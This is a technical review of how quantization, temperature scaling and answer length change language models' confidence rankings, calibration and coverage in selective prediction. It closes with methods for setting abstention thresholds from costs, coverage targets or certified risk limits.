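A seemingly uniform loss of confidence can still reorder answers. The standard way to lower a model's confidence across the board is to raise its temperature T. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, and temperature divides every logit by T first:

p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T).

Dividing the logits for every question by the same temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. The largest logit stays the largest, so the model's choice on a multiple-choice question does not change, but its confidence falls on every question except those where all the logits are equal.

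For example, a model might answer two questions with three options each. On the first, the logits are 3, 2.5 and −10, so one alternative is close to the top option and the other has almost no probability. On the second, they are 3, 1.5 and 1.5, so the top option has a larger lead, but both alternatives are still plausible.

| Logits | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
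| 3, 2.5, −10 | 0.622 | 0.538 |
| 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.691 | 0.452 |

At T = 1 the model is more confident on the second question, but above about T = 1.44 the order reverses, and at T = 3 it is more confident on the first. A threshold of 0.65 at T = 1 accepts only the second answer, and no threshold at T = 3 can do the same. Flattening the distribution reduces the effect of the gap between the top option and the alternatives, so the number of alternatives matters more.

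With only two options, changing the temperature cannot change how answers rank by confidence. If the gap between the logits is Δ, the confidence at temperature T is 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T)), which rises with Δ at every temperature, so the answers always rank by Δ. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves this case. Some papers state the result without restricting it to two options. For example, *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (2024) states that temperature scaling "will not modify the ranking" by top probability, which is not always true with three or more options.

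It is less clear how often swaps happen in practice. Rabanser and Papernot give a three-option example but expect swaps to be very rare, because any two answers cross only at isolated temperatures. That reason seems insufficient, because the pair in the table crosses at 1.44 and stays swapped at every higher temperature. The number of swaps therefore depends on how many pairs cross anywhere between the old temperature and the new one. Their experiments do support their expectation, however. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling improved calibration and left selective performance largely unchanged.

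Galil and colleagues saw larger effects in 523 image classifiers with 1,000 categories. Fitting a temperature improved AUROC for most of them but tended to worsen it for those that needed a temperature above 1, which lowers confidence. Temperature can reorder answers by confidence much more with hundreds of categories than with the four options of an exam question, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models.

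When a language model samples free text, temperature also changes its answers. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran two Llama-3-8B models and Mistral-7B at seven temperatures. From the lowest temperature (0.1) to the highest (2.0), AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.15, while accuracy fell. The base Llama model's accuracy on trivia questions dropped from 59.2% to 33.6%. The invariance argument does not cover this case, because the model's answers changed.

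### Longer answers lose more

Answer length causes a more predictable kind of reordering when the confidence score is the joint probability of an answer's tokens. Suppose quantization lowers every token's probability by 2%. A 5-token answer keeps 0.98⁵, or 90%, of its joint probability, while a 50-token answer keeps 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%.

A short answer that started at 0.60 would fall to 0.54, and a long one that started at 0.70 would fall to 0.25. With a threshold of 0.50, both would pass before quantization, but only the short one would pass afterward. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would readmit the long answer, but it would also admit every 5-token answer whose original confidence was at least 0.28. If all the answers had the same length, their confidence would fall by the same factor and their ranking would stay the same.

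*Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs* (2026) uses this joint probability as its basic confidence score for questions about images. Answers to such questions are usually only a few words long, so length can do little harm. Length could do much more harm in a system that gives explanations or writes code.

Length normalization fixes the problem in this example because every answer's score then falls by the same 2%. But real drops in confidence differ from token to token. *Precision on Demand* (2026) compared a small model at two precisions and found that both the divergence between the two versions and the rate of flipped tokens varied with the model's uncertainty at each token. Two answers of equal length can therefore lose different amounts if one contains more tokens the model is uncertain about, and length normalization does not correct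 for that.

Quantization can also make reasoning models write longer chains of thought, according to *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026). The proposed explanation is that rounding noise at uncertain points makes the model more likely to choose words such as "Wait" or "But", which start a new line of reasoning. If the joint score covers the reasoning as well as the final answer, the extra tokens lower confidence further on the questions where this happens.

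### A model with shift and noise

Temperature and length reorder answers in a regular way. Rounding errors also move individual answers up or down more or less at random, and a simple model from signal detection theory shows how much harm this does. The theory describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains that the theory separates the observer's sensitivity (d′) from the placement of the threshold (the criterion). In selective prediction, the evidence is the language model's confidence, the signal is a right answer, and the criterion is the abstention threshold.

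Assume that confidence, on a suitable scale such as log-odds, follows a bell curve among right answers and another bell curve with a lower mean among wrong answers. Both have the same standard deviation σ. Then d′ is the distance between the two means divided by σ. The difference between a random right answer and a random wrong one also follows a bell curve, with mean d′σ and standard deviation σ√2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is

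AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For d′ = 1, AUROC is 0.760.

If quantization lowers every confidence by the same amount on this scale, the means for right and wrong answers fall equally and d′ does not change. If it lowers confidence by 0.3σ on right answers and 0.1σ on wrong ones, d′ drops to 0.8 and AUROC to 0.714.

Independent noise with standard deviation τ leaves the two means alone and widens both curves, from σ to √(σ² + τ²). With θ = τ/σ, the new AUROC is

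Φ(d′ / √(2(1 + θ²))).

*Correcting AUC for Measurement Error* (Rosner, Tworoger and Qiu, 2015) gives an equivalent formula for medical tests, where laboratory error makes a biomarker look less informative than it is. Noise half as large as the original spread (θ = 0.5) lowers AUROC from 0.760 to 0.736.

That loss is small at a lenient setting but larger at a strict one. If 78.5% of the answers are right, as in the 1,000-question example, the selective risk at 70% coverage is 12.6% before the noise and 13.5% after it. But if the system may err on only 5% of the answers it gives, its coverage falls from 21% to 14%, so it answers a third fewer questions.

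### How well the assumptions hold

Cacioli tested whether confidence in right and wrong answers follows bell curves with equal spread. If the spreads were equal, the z-ROC slope would be 1. It was between 0.52 and 0.84 for all three models at all temperatures, so confidence varied more among right answers than among wrong ones. The instruction-tuned models' confidence scores also departed somewhat from normality. The noise formula for AUROC still holds when the spreads are unequal, because θ² can stand for the total noise variance divided by the total original variance, as Rosner and colleagues explain. But unequal spread changes the shape of the risk-coverage curve, so the coverage figures above are only a rough guide. Cacioli tested only 5-bit copies of the models and did not compare them with full-precision versions.

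Khan and Tiwari (2026) test "shift plus noise" most directly in *Sirius-Tiamat*. They rounded the weights of Laya, a model with 421 million parameters. Laya reads a text, a question and a few named options, then gives each option a probability in a single pass, without generating text. For 1,494 synthetic questions, they measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the full-precision model's top option minus that of its best rival. They then fitted a straight line to predict the margin after rounding from the margin before it.

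The first four columns of figures below are theirs. The last is calculated by putting the noise implied by R² (the share of the variation that the line explains) into the formula above, for a score with an initial AUROC of 0.760.

| Bits | Slope | Offset | Noise (standard deviation) | R² | AUROC under the noise model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.760 |
| 6 | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.756 |
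| 5 | 1.01 | −0.10 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.748 |
| 4 | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 0.72 | 0.726 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 0.39 | 0.671 |

The slope stays close to 1, so rounding did not flatten this model's probabilities the way a higher temperature would. Khan and Tiwari contrast this with Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), who proposed that quantization shrinks margins roughly proportionally in 16 language models. The disagreement matters little for the ranking of margins, because a straight line with any positive slope keeps their order, whether it shrinks or shifts them. The noise around the line reorders them, and at 4 bits it was already about 0.6 times as large as the original spread.

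Noise may cause part of the downward offset. The margin compares one option with the best of several rivals, and random errors raise the highest rival score on average even when they leave each rival's average score unchanged. A fall in confidence on the original answers can therefore be a side effect of the same noise that scrambles the ranking, rather than a harmless shift.

Other evidence mostly supports treating the errors as approximately noise. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) assumes roughly zero-mean noise on the margin to explain why quantized agents mostly make mistakes the original model already made. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tested LLaDA and Dream, two language models that fill in many tokens at once, after rounding both the weights and the numbers passed between layers to 4 bits. A bell curve with a single width matched the rate of flipped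 tokens to within 0.1 percentage points on average for LLaDA and 0.8 for Dream. About half of the tokens with a margin below 0.1 flipped, as expected when noise acts on a near-tie.

The approximation has limits. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), which compares runs of the same model at different numerical precisions, reports that the errors in individual logits are neither normally distributed nor independent. In the experiments on Qwen3-0.6B, the size of the disturbance also depended on the model's initial certainty. Most importantly, the noise model assumes that quantization changes only the ranking of answers and not whether each one is correct, so it probably understates the harm at low bit widths.

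In Khan and Tiwari's experiments, layer deletion is a better example of a nearly even drop in confidence than quantization. Removing the top 6 of Laya's 28 layers changed only 0.7% of its decisions and left the ranking nearly intact, but raised ECE by 33 percentage points. Rounding the weights to 4 bits changed 5.5% of the decisions but moved ECE by less than half a percentage point.

The damage also depended on the questions. Rounding to 4 bits changed 4.3% of the decisions on synthetic questions like those in Laya's training data, and 21.4% on 800 questions from public benchmarks, which the model answered poorly even at full precision. Only 4% of the synthetic questions had a margin below 1, compared with 59% of the benchmark questions, so the same noise could change far more of the benchmark decisions.

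## Measured effects on separating right answers from wrong ones

In Qwen3 text models, AUROC usually changed by 0.01 or less at 8 bits. At 4 bits, it fell by at most 0.017 in the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The fullest test of selective prediction, which used questions about images, found a much larger loss in one of its two models when the system was allowed very few mistakes.

### AUROC in text models

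Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam-style questions with up to ten options each. Every model wrote a short explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the prompt told it to express any doubt in words. The authors took three confidence scores from each response:

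- the length-normalized probability of all its tokens;
- the number the model stated;
- a hedging score, for which a second model read the response without the number and rated how sure it sounded.

They also tested quantized versions of the Qwen3 family, in FP8 (an 8-bit floating-point format) and 4-bit AWQ. Each cell below gives the value before quantization, then after.

| Qwen3 model | Format | Accuracy | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, hedging |
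|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | FP8 | 24.8% → 25.0% | 0.570 → 0.570 | 0.526 → 0.532 | 0.763 → 0.749 |
| 1.7B | FP8 | 39.9% → 39.5% | 0.616 → 0.612 | 0.584 → 0.611 | 0.778 → 0.770 |
| 4B | FP8 | 52.9% → 53.0% | 0.654 → 0.652 | 0.691 → 0.689 | 0.743 → 0.734 |
| 8B | FP8 | 58.7% → 58.8% | 0.572 → 0.571 | 0.712 → 0.708 | 0.732 → 0.730 |
| 14B | FP8 | 63.2% → 63.0% | 0.700 → 0.699 | 0.704 → 0.706 | 0.723 → 0.733 |
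| 14B | AWQ | 63.2% → 61.5% | 0.700 → 0.695 | 0.704 → 0.700 | 0.723 → 0.715 |
| 32B | AWQ | 69.7% → 71.1% | 0.688 → 0.676 | 0.689 → 0.672 | 0.705 → 0.706 |

Tao and colleagues conclude that quantization makes confidence slightly worse, typically by less than 5%, and that small models suffer more. The AUROC figures support the first conclusion better than the second. Of the three scores, only the hedging score dropped most in the smallest model. The other two dropped most in the 32B model under AWQ, and one of them, the stated number, became more informative in the two smallest models. The effects of size and format are hard to separate because only the 14B model has results in both formats. In that model, AWQ did slightly worse than FP8 on all three scores.

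Even the drop from 0.688 to 0.676 could be partly chance. With roughly 10,000 usable answers, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.005, so the drop of 0.012 is less than two standard errors of the difference. The scores also exclude responses from which no answer or confidence could be extracted, 17% on average, so the two versions of a model may not have been scored on the same questions.

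The small models' hedging scores call for particular caution because these models often ignored the required format, and the judge tended to rate such responses as unsure. Many of those responses were also wrong, so the score separated right answers from wrong ones partly by detecting failures to follow instructions.

Model choice and reasoning mode affect AUROC much more than quantization does. The AUROC of the token probabilities is 0.654 for the 4B model and 0.572 for the 8B model. Switching the 8B model to its reasoning mode raises its AUROC to 0.785.

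### Four subjects at two precisions

In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct the same 3,000 TriviaQA questions at 16 bits and in Q5_K_M, a llama.cpp format with roughly 5 bits per weight. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

| Subject | Questions | AUROC at 16 bits | AUROC at about 5 bits |
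|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 847 | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| History | 956 | 0.672 | 0.669 |
| Geography | 581 | 0.668 | 0.629 |
| Science | 616 | 0.643 | 0.619 |

The subjects rank in the same order at both precisions, and Cacioli concludes that quantization doesn't change the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Four subjects are too few to support that conclusion. Two random orderings of four items match one time in 24, and the top three subjects at 16 bits are only 0.012 apart. The order could also stay the same if that ability declined in every subject.

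The largest change within a subject is 0.039, in geography. Each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02, so the data are consistent with both no change and a moderate loss. The average AUROC, weighted by the number of questions, is 0.668 at 16 bits and 0.663 at 5 bits. The model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, so two runs at the same precision would also have differed somewhat.

The reshaping in the paper's title concerns another measure, the M-ratio, which divides meta-d′ by d′ to adjust for how hard the questions are. Here d′ describes how well the model answers the questions, not how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed link between confidence and correctness. For arts questions, the M-ratio was 0.606 at 5 bits and 1.542 at 16. Cacioli attributes the change to d′, which was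 0.891 at 5 bits and 0.559 at 16, but meta-d′ also differed, at 0.540 and 0.862, and contributed about as much. The ratio becomes unstable when d′ is small, and for science questions d′ was below 0.5 at both precisions. AUROC involves no such division, which helps explain why it changed less.

### The same answers, scored by a rougher copy

When a quantized model answers the questions itself, its AUROC depends on both which answers it gets right and how it ranks them. To isolate the effect of ranking, Khan and Allan Kevin T kept the answers of an 8-bit copy and scored each one by the probability that a lower-bit copy of the same model gave it.

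For Qwen3-0.6B, the 6-bit copy's probabilities ranked the answers with an AUROC of 0.688, compared with 0.686 for the 8-bit copy's own entropy. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 0.766 and 0.767 on half the questions. So 6-bit rounding did not worsen the ranking overall, even though the 6-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B would have answered about one question in six differently.

Further rounding removed most of the information that the smaller model's confidence carried about which answers were right. With groups of 128 weights, AUROC was 0.550 at 4 bits and 0.472, slightly worse than guessing, at 3 bits. This severe test shows that confidence can become almost useless for ranking answers even when the answers stay exactly the same, but it does not show how a 4-bit copy ranks its own answers.

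### Confidence from several samples

Tao and colleagues also scored the answers of five Qwen3 models by consistency. They sampled ten more answers to each question and measured how many contradicted the original one. FP8 did not lower the AUROC of this score in any of the five models. The AUROC rose from 0.734 to 0.750 in the 8B model and stayed at 0.768 in the 14B model.

Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, compared semantic entropy with several other scores in eight models with one to 13 billion weights. Their 116 experiments covered trivia, search queries, reading comprehension and arithmetic word problems, with models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and answers of either a few words or one sentence. They report that quantization slightly lowered AUROC and left the order of the methods largely the same. AUROC fell more for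 ordinary semantic entropy than for their own variant, which adjusts the probability of each sampled answer according to how unstable it appears to be.

The loss is hard to quantify because the paper summarizes each precision by how often one method beats another, a figure that would not change if every method got worse by the same amount. The set of models also changes between precisions. For sentence-length answers, the 16-bit results cover three Llama models, while the 8-bit and 4-bit results add two Mistral models.

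There is little evidence on longer outputs. The semantic-entropy experiments use answers of at most one sentence, and Tao and colleagues' token score covers an option letter and a brief explanation. Neither study compares a reasoning model's confidence before and after quantization, so they don't show whether Qwen3-8B's large gain in reasoning mode would survive at 4 bits.

### Calibration error is a poor substitute

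Many quantization studies report ECE but no measure of ranking. Across 80 models, Tao and colleagues found that ECE and ranking were only weakly related, and almost unrelated for the hedging score. Under AWQ, for example, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose and the ECE of its token probabilities improved from 0.149 to 0.135, but the AUROC of those probabilities fell. Someone who checked only accuracy and calibration would have concluded that quantization had improved the model.

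In *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) show how often different measures get worse after 4-bit quantization. They tested eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights on nine text benchmarks, for a total of 72 model-benchmark pairs.

| Quantizer | Accuracy worse | ECE worse | Brier score worse |
|---|---|---|---|
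| bitsandbytes (NF4) | 84.7% | 66.7% | 81.9% |
| GPTQ with Wikipedia text | 76.4% | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| GPTQ with web text | 83.3% | 65.3% | 77.8% |

With GPTQ and Wikipedia text, the Brier score got worse in 60 of the 72 combinations and ECE in only 42. Since the Brier score also reflects accuracy and separation, quantization probably did harm in many cases where ECE did not get worse. These counts don't show how large the harm was or whether it came from lost accuracy or a worse ranking.

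### Coverage at strict risk targets

*Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs* directly measures how many questions a system can answer at a given risk target, which neither AUROC nor ECE shows. The study tested Idefics3-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B on VQAv2, a benchmark of short questions about photographs, using greedy decoding and the joint probability of the answer as the confidence score.

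They compared two ways of rounding the weights, HQQ and MBQ. HQQ uses no data. MBQ, which is designed for models that handle both images and text, uses 128 sample items and accounts for how sensitive the model's output is to image tokens and to text tokens. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Weights | Accuracy | ECE | Coverage at 0.5% risk | Coverage at 1% risk | Coverage at 5% risk | AURC |
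|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3 | 16-bit | 79.3 | 5.1 | 14.2 | 23.6 | 53.3 | 6.3 |
| Idefics3 | 4-bit MBQ | 78.1 | 5.2 | 8.1 | 18.0 | 49.3 | 7.0 |
| Idefics3 | 4-bit HQQ | 77.2 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 16.3 | 48.3 | 7.4 |
| Idefics3 | 3-bit MBQ | 71.2 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 33.5 | 10.6 |
| Idefics3 | 3-bit HQQ | 64.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 8.0 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2-VL | 16-bit | 83.0 | 3.5 | 31.8 | 42.6 | 70.4 | 3.8 |
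| Qwen2-VL | 4-bit MBQ | 82.5 | 3.7 | 27.9 | 41.1 | 69.2 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | 4-bit HQQ | 82.2 | 4.0 | 28.3 | 39.5 | 68.1 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3-bit MBQ | 81.2 | 4.6 | 28.0 | 37.7 | 65.2 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3-bit HQQ | 80.1 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 21.2 | 58.2 | 5.5 |

At 8 bits little changed, and coverage at 1% risk stayed within half a point of its original value in both models. At 4 bits with MBQ, Idefics3 lost 1.2 points of accuracy and almost a quarter of its coverage at 1% risk, while its ECE rose by only 0.1. At 3 bits with MBQ, its ECE was better than at full precision, but the model could answer only 7.2% of the questions at 1% risk, down from 23.6%.

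Qwen2-VL lost far less coverage with MBQ, which reduced it from 42.6% to 41.1% at 4 bits and to 37.7% at 3 bits. 3-bit HQQ halved the model's coverage but lowered its accuracy by less than three percentage points.

Another measure, effective reliability, gives credit for right answers, subtracts a penalty for wrong ones and counts an abstention as zero. With a penalty of 100 per wrong answer and a confidence threshold chosen on separate questions, Idefics3 scored 12.3 at 16 bits, 9.3 with 4-bit MBQ and 3.3 with 3-bit MBQ. With 3-bit HQQ it scored −0.3, slightly worse than a system that never answered. These results all use the model's own probabilities, but a small confidence model trained on labelled answers recovers much of the loss.

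The closest counterpart for text, *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), uses a more lenient target. It tests three models with 4 to 8 billion weights on the 1,172 science questions of ARC-Challenge. The method sets the threshold on half of the questions to keep the error rate at or below 10% on the other half. At 16 bits, Qwen3-4B could answer 84.9% of the questions, Llama-3.1-8B 69.5% and Gemma-3-4B 29.4%. The error rate also stayed under 10% at 8 and 4 bits. Coverage was more sensitive to precision, especially for Gemma at 4 bits, and Gemma already had the weakest confidence scores. A quantized system can therefore meet its risk target but be less useful because it answers fewer questions.

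### Lost accuracy or lost ranking

Quantization can lower coverage by making more answers wrong or by making confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A risk-coverage curve combines both effects. One way to separate them is to calculate what the area under the curve (AURC) would be if confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one.

Let e be the error rate when the model answers every question. With a perfect ranking, the system gives all its right answers first, so its risk is zero up to a coverage of 1 − e. At any higher coverage c, it has also given c − (1 − e) wrong answers, and its risk is 1 − (1 − e)/c. The area under this curve from 1 − e to 1 is

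best possible AURC = e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e).

The best possible AURC depends only on accuracy, so if it rises by as much as the measured AURC, lost accuracy can account for the whole change. The figures below are for MBQ, in percent.

| Model | Weights | Error rate | Best possible AURC | Measured AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3 | 16-bit | 20.7 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| Idefics3 | 4-bit | 21.9 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
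| Idefics3 | 3-bit | 28.8 | 4.6 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 16-bit | 17.0 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | 4-bit | 17.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3-bit | 18.8 | 1.9 | 4.5 |

At 4 bits, lost accuracy explains nearly all of Qwen2-VL's 0.1-point rise in AURC, but only 0.3 points of Idefics3's 0.7-point rise. These estimates are approximate because the formula treats every answer as right or wrong, while VQAv2 gives partial credit for some. Rounding in the published figures also matters a lot for a rise as small as Qwen2-VL's.

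The formula also understates how much of the rise in AURC comes from lost accuracy. Real rankings are imperfect, so when more answers are wrong, more wrong answers rank high enough to be accepted, even if the ranking is no worse than before. The bell-curve model from the discussion of shift and noise accounts for this, and it needs an AUROC of about 0.85 to match Idefics3's AURC at 16 bits. If AUROC stayed there while accuracy fell to its 4-bit level, AURC would rise by about 0.5 points. On this estimate, lost accuracy explains roughly 70% of the rise at 4 bits and an even larger share at 3 bits.

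AURC averages over all levels of coverage, though, and the result is different at a strict risk target. Suppose quantization makes more answers wrong but does not change how confidence is distributed among the right answers or among the wrong ones. At any given threshold, the ratio of wrong to right answers then rises by the same factor,

[e′ / (1 − e′)] / [e / (1 − e)],

where e′ is the error rate after quantization. For Idefics3 with 4-bit MBQ the factor is 1.07. To keep its risk at 1%, the system would have to use the threshold that gave a risk of 0.93% before. Interpolating between the published coverages at 0.5% and 1% risk, and allowing for the smaller number of right answers, gives an expected coverage of about 22%. The measured coverage is 18%.

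| Model | Weights | Coverage at 1% risk before | Expected from lost accuracy alone | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3 | 4-bit MBQ | 23.6% | 22.0% | 18.0% |
| Idefics3 | 4-bit HQQ | 23.6% | 20.9% | 16.3% |
| Idefics3 | 3-bit MBQ | 23.6% | 15.2% | 7.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 4-bit MBQ | 42.6% | 41.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen2-VL | 4-bit HQQ | 42.6% | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3-bit MBQ | 42.6% | 39.3% | 37.7% |
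| Qwen2-VL | 3-bit HQQ | 42.6% | 37.5% | 21.2% |

For Idefics3 at 4 bits, lost accuracy accounts for only about 1.6 of the 5.6 points of coverage lost with MBQ and 2.7 of the 7.3 lost with HQQ. Most of the loss at this target therefore comes from worse separation of right from wrong answers among the most confident ones. For Qwen2-VL, lost accuracy accounts for about two-thirds of the loss with MBQ at both 4 and 3 bits, but less than a quarter with 3-bit HQQ. These are rough estimates, but the gap between expected and measured coverage in Idefics3 is too large to be interpolation error.

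### Does the damage fall where the system abstains anyway?

In theory, quantization should leave selective prediction largely unaffected. Rounding mostly changes answers the model was already unsure about, and a selective predictor withholds answers when its confidence is below a threshold. If all the changed answers fall below that threshold, the user never sees them.

Yang and colleagues prove a result that supports the first step. Let γ be the gap between the logits of the model's top two options. If quantization changes every option's logit by less than γ/2, the model's choice cannot change. If it raises the runner-up's logit relative to the top option's by more than γ, the runner-up overtakes the top option. Small changes can therefore alter the model's choice only when the top two options are nearly tied. This fits the measurements by Proskurina and colleagues and by Dutta and colleagues,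 both of which found that low-confidence predictions changed most.

However, the result guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and the decision to abstain also depends on the confidence. Suppose a model chooses between two options whose scores differ by γ = 3, which gives a confidence of 0.95. If quantization moves each score by at most 1, the answer cannot change, because 1 is less than γ/2 = 1.5. But the gap can end up anywhere between 1 and 5, and the confidence anywhere between 0.73 and 0.99, so a right answer can fall below a threshold of 0.90. Confidence can also rise. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that divides its probability 0.51 to 0.49 before quantization and 0.95 to 0.05 after it. The answer is the same, but a system that would have abstained now gives it.

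A model's confidence in a correct answer can also drop sharply under fairly mild rounding, at least in very small models. Khan and Allan Kevin T show two science questions that the 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B answered correctly with confidences of 0.82 and 0.83. The 6-bit copy gave the same answers probabilities of 0.31 and 0.38. Both examples come from questions on which the copies disagreed strongly, so they show that such drops happen but not how often.

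In the tests on images, the quantized models lost a larger share of their coverage at stricter risk targets. This suggests that the damage is not confined to unsure answers, because under a strict target the system gives only its most confident ones. With 4-bit MBQ, Idefics3 lost 8% of its original coverage at the 5% risk target, 24% at the 1% target and 43% at the 0.5% target. Qwen2-VL lost 2%, 4% and 12%. The figures for the strictest target are noisier because they depend on very few wrong answers, but both models show the same trend.

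A strict risk target allows so few mistakes that even rare changes among the most confident answers matter. On 10,000 questions, Idefics3 at 16 bits could give 2,360 answers at 1% risk, about 24 of them wrong. If quantization moved 12 more wrong answers into that group, the risk would rise to 1.5%. At the 5% target, the system would give 5,330 answers, about 267 of them wrong, and 12 more would raise the risk only to 5.2%. Those 12 answers are about 0.1% of all the questions, so quantization could do almost all of its damage to low-confidence answers and still seriously reduce the coverage of a system with a strict target.

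The study does not report what happened to individual answers, so the lost coverage could come from wrong answers that gained confidence, right answers that lost it, or both. Either way, the argument holds better for a system that tolerates 5% errors than for one that tolerates 1%, and better for Qwen2-VL than for Idefics3. Idefics3 also lost more accuracy with 4-bit MBQ, 1.2 points against 0.5 for Qwen2-VL. But an operator who saw only that 1.2-point drop would have had little reason to expect Idefics3 to lose almost a quarter of its coverage at 1% risk.

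## Thresholds carried over from the full-precision model

Measuring coverage at a risk target requires finding the right threshold for each version of the model, but an operator who puts a quantized model into a running system may keep the old threshold. A threshold of 0.80 accepts the same answers whether the operator derived it from costs, a target coverage or a limit on risk. But because these derivations serve different purposes, the threshold needs a different correction after quantization in each case.

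### A threshold from costs

Suppose a wrong answer costs e, abstaining costs a and a right answer costs nothing. If an answer is right with probability p, giving it has an expected cost of (1 − p)e. The system should answer when this is no more than a, which means when

p ≥ 1 − a/e.

If the penalty for abstaining is a = 1 and the penalty for a wrong answer is e = 5, the threshold is 0.80. The rule comes from C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition, including the 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. If a right answer earns a benefit b, the threshold becomes (e − a)/(e + b). The effective reliability score from the tests on images uses b = 1, e = 100 and a = 0, so a calibrated system should answer only when its confidence is above 0.990.

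The formula doesn't depend on the model, so it gives a threshold of 0.80 before and after quantization. But this threshold works only if the confidence is calibrated. If quantization lowers confidence to 0.75 for answers that are right 85% of the time, the system abstains at a loss of 1, when answering would have had an expected loss of 0.75. If it raises confidence to 0.85 for answers that are right 70% of the time, the system answers, with an expected loss of 1.5.

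Raw confidence is often too inaccurate for this rule even before low-bit rounding. Khan and Allan Kevin T measured an ECE of 0.181 for 8-bit Qwen3-0.6B and 0.212 for 8-bit Qwen3-1.7B, and both were overconfident. If answers at 0.80 confidence were right only 62% of the time, each would cost 1.9 on average, nearly twice as much as abstaining. An operator who uses the cost rule therefore has to correct the confidence but can keep the same threshold.

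### A threshold from a target coverage

Some operators want the system to answer a fixed share of questions, such as 70% if their staff can handle only the other 30%. They can run the quantized model on 1,000 recent unlabeled questions, sort the answers from most to least confident, and set the threshold at the confidence of the 700th. The standard error of the resulting coverage is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.4 percentage points, so coverage on similar questions will usually be within three points of the target.

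A fixed threshold can miss such a target badly even when the ranking is stable. Li (2026), in *Seeing the Options*, trained a model to pick the right image from a list, such as a button on a web page, or to report that none fits. Across checkpoints of a single training run, the model correctly abstained on 27% to 94% of the cases with no right option, while its ranking accuracy stayed between 90% and 93%. The scores drifted because the training objective barely constrained their overall level. Li compared models at a fixed quantile of their own scores instead of a fixed threshold. These checkpoints differed in training rather than precision, so the size of the drift doesn't carry over to quantization.

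Resetting a threshold corrects a shift in the scores but cannot restore lost information. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) measured this for probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. When a disturbance shifted the scores by a large uniform amount, a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy that retraining the probe would have. When the disturbance weakened the signal, it recovered only 17% in one case and 37% in another.

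### A threshold from a limit on risk

An operator who wants at most 10% of the given answers to be wrong needs labelled questions. The observed error rate alone is not enough, because a small sample can look good by luck. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a procedure that allows for this:

1. Run the model on labelled questions and record each answer's confidence and whether it is right.
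2. Choose a list of K candidate thresholds without looking at which answers are right.
3. For each candidate, count the answers that pass (n) and the wrong ones among them (k).
4. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate from n and k.
5. Use the most lenient threshold whose bound is within the limit. If there is none, the system cannot meet the limit with this model and this confidence score.

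The fourth step can use the Clopper-Pearson bound. This is the error rate U at which a system would make k or fewer errors in n answers with probability δ, where δ is the accepted chance of being misled:

Σ C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i from 0 to k.

With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − U)ⁿ = δ. For 95% certainty, δ is 0.05, and certifying a risk under 10% takes 29 answers without an error, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Certifying a risk under 1% takes 299. A single error raises these numbers to 46 and 473. Only answers that pass the threshold count, so if a fifth of all answers pass, getting 299 requires about 1,500 labelled questions.

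Even a good system can fail a test this small. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, it will give 299 answers without an error only 22% of the time.

Testing more thresholds requires more error-free answers, because each test is another chance to accept an unsafe threshold by luck. Dong and Shinnou's proof therefore replaces δ with δ/K, where K is the number of thresholds tested. With 100 thresholds, the minimums of 29 and 299 error-free answers rise to 73 and 757. The paper's pseudocode omits this division, so a program that follows it exactly does not have the proven guarantee.

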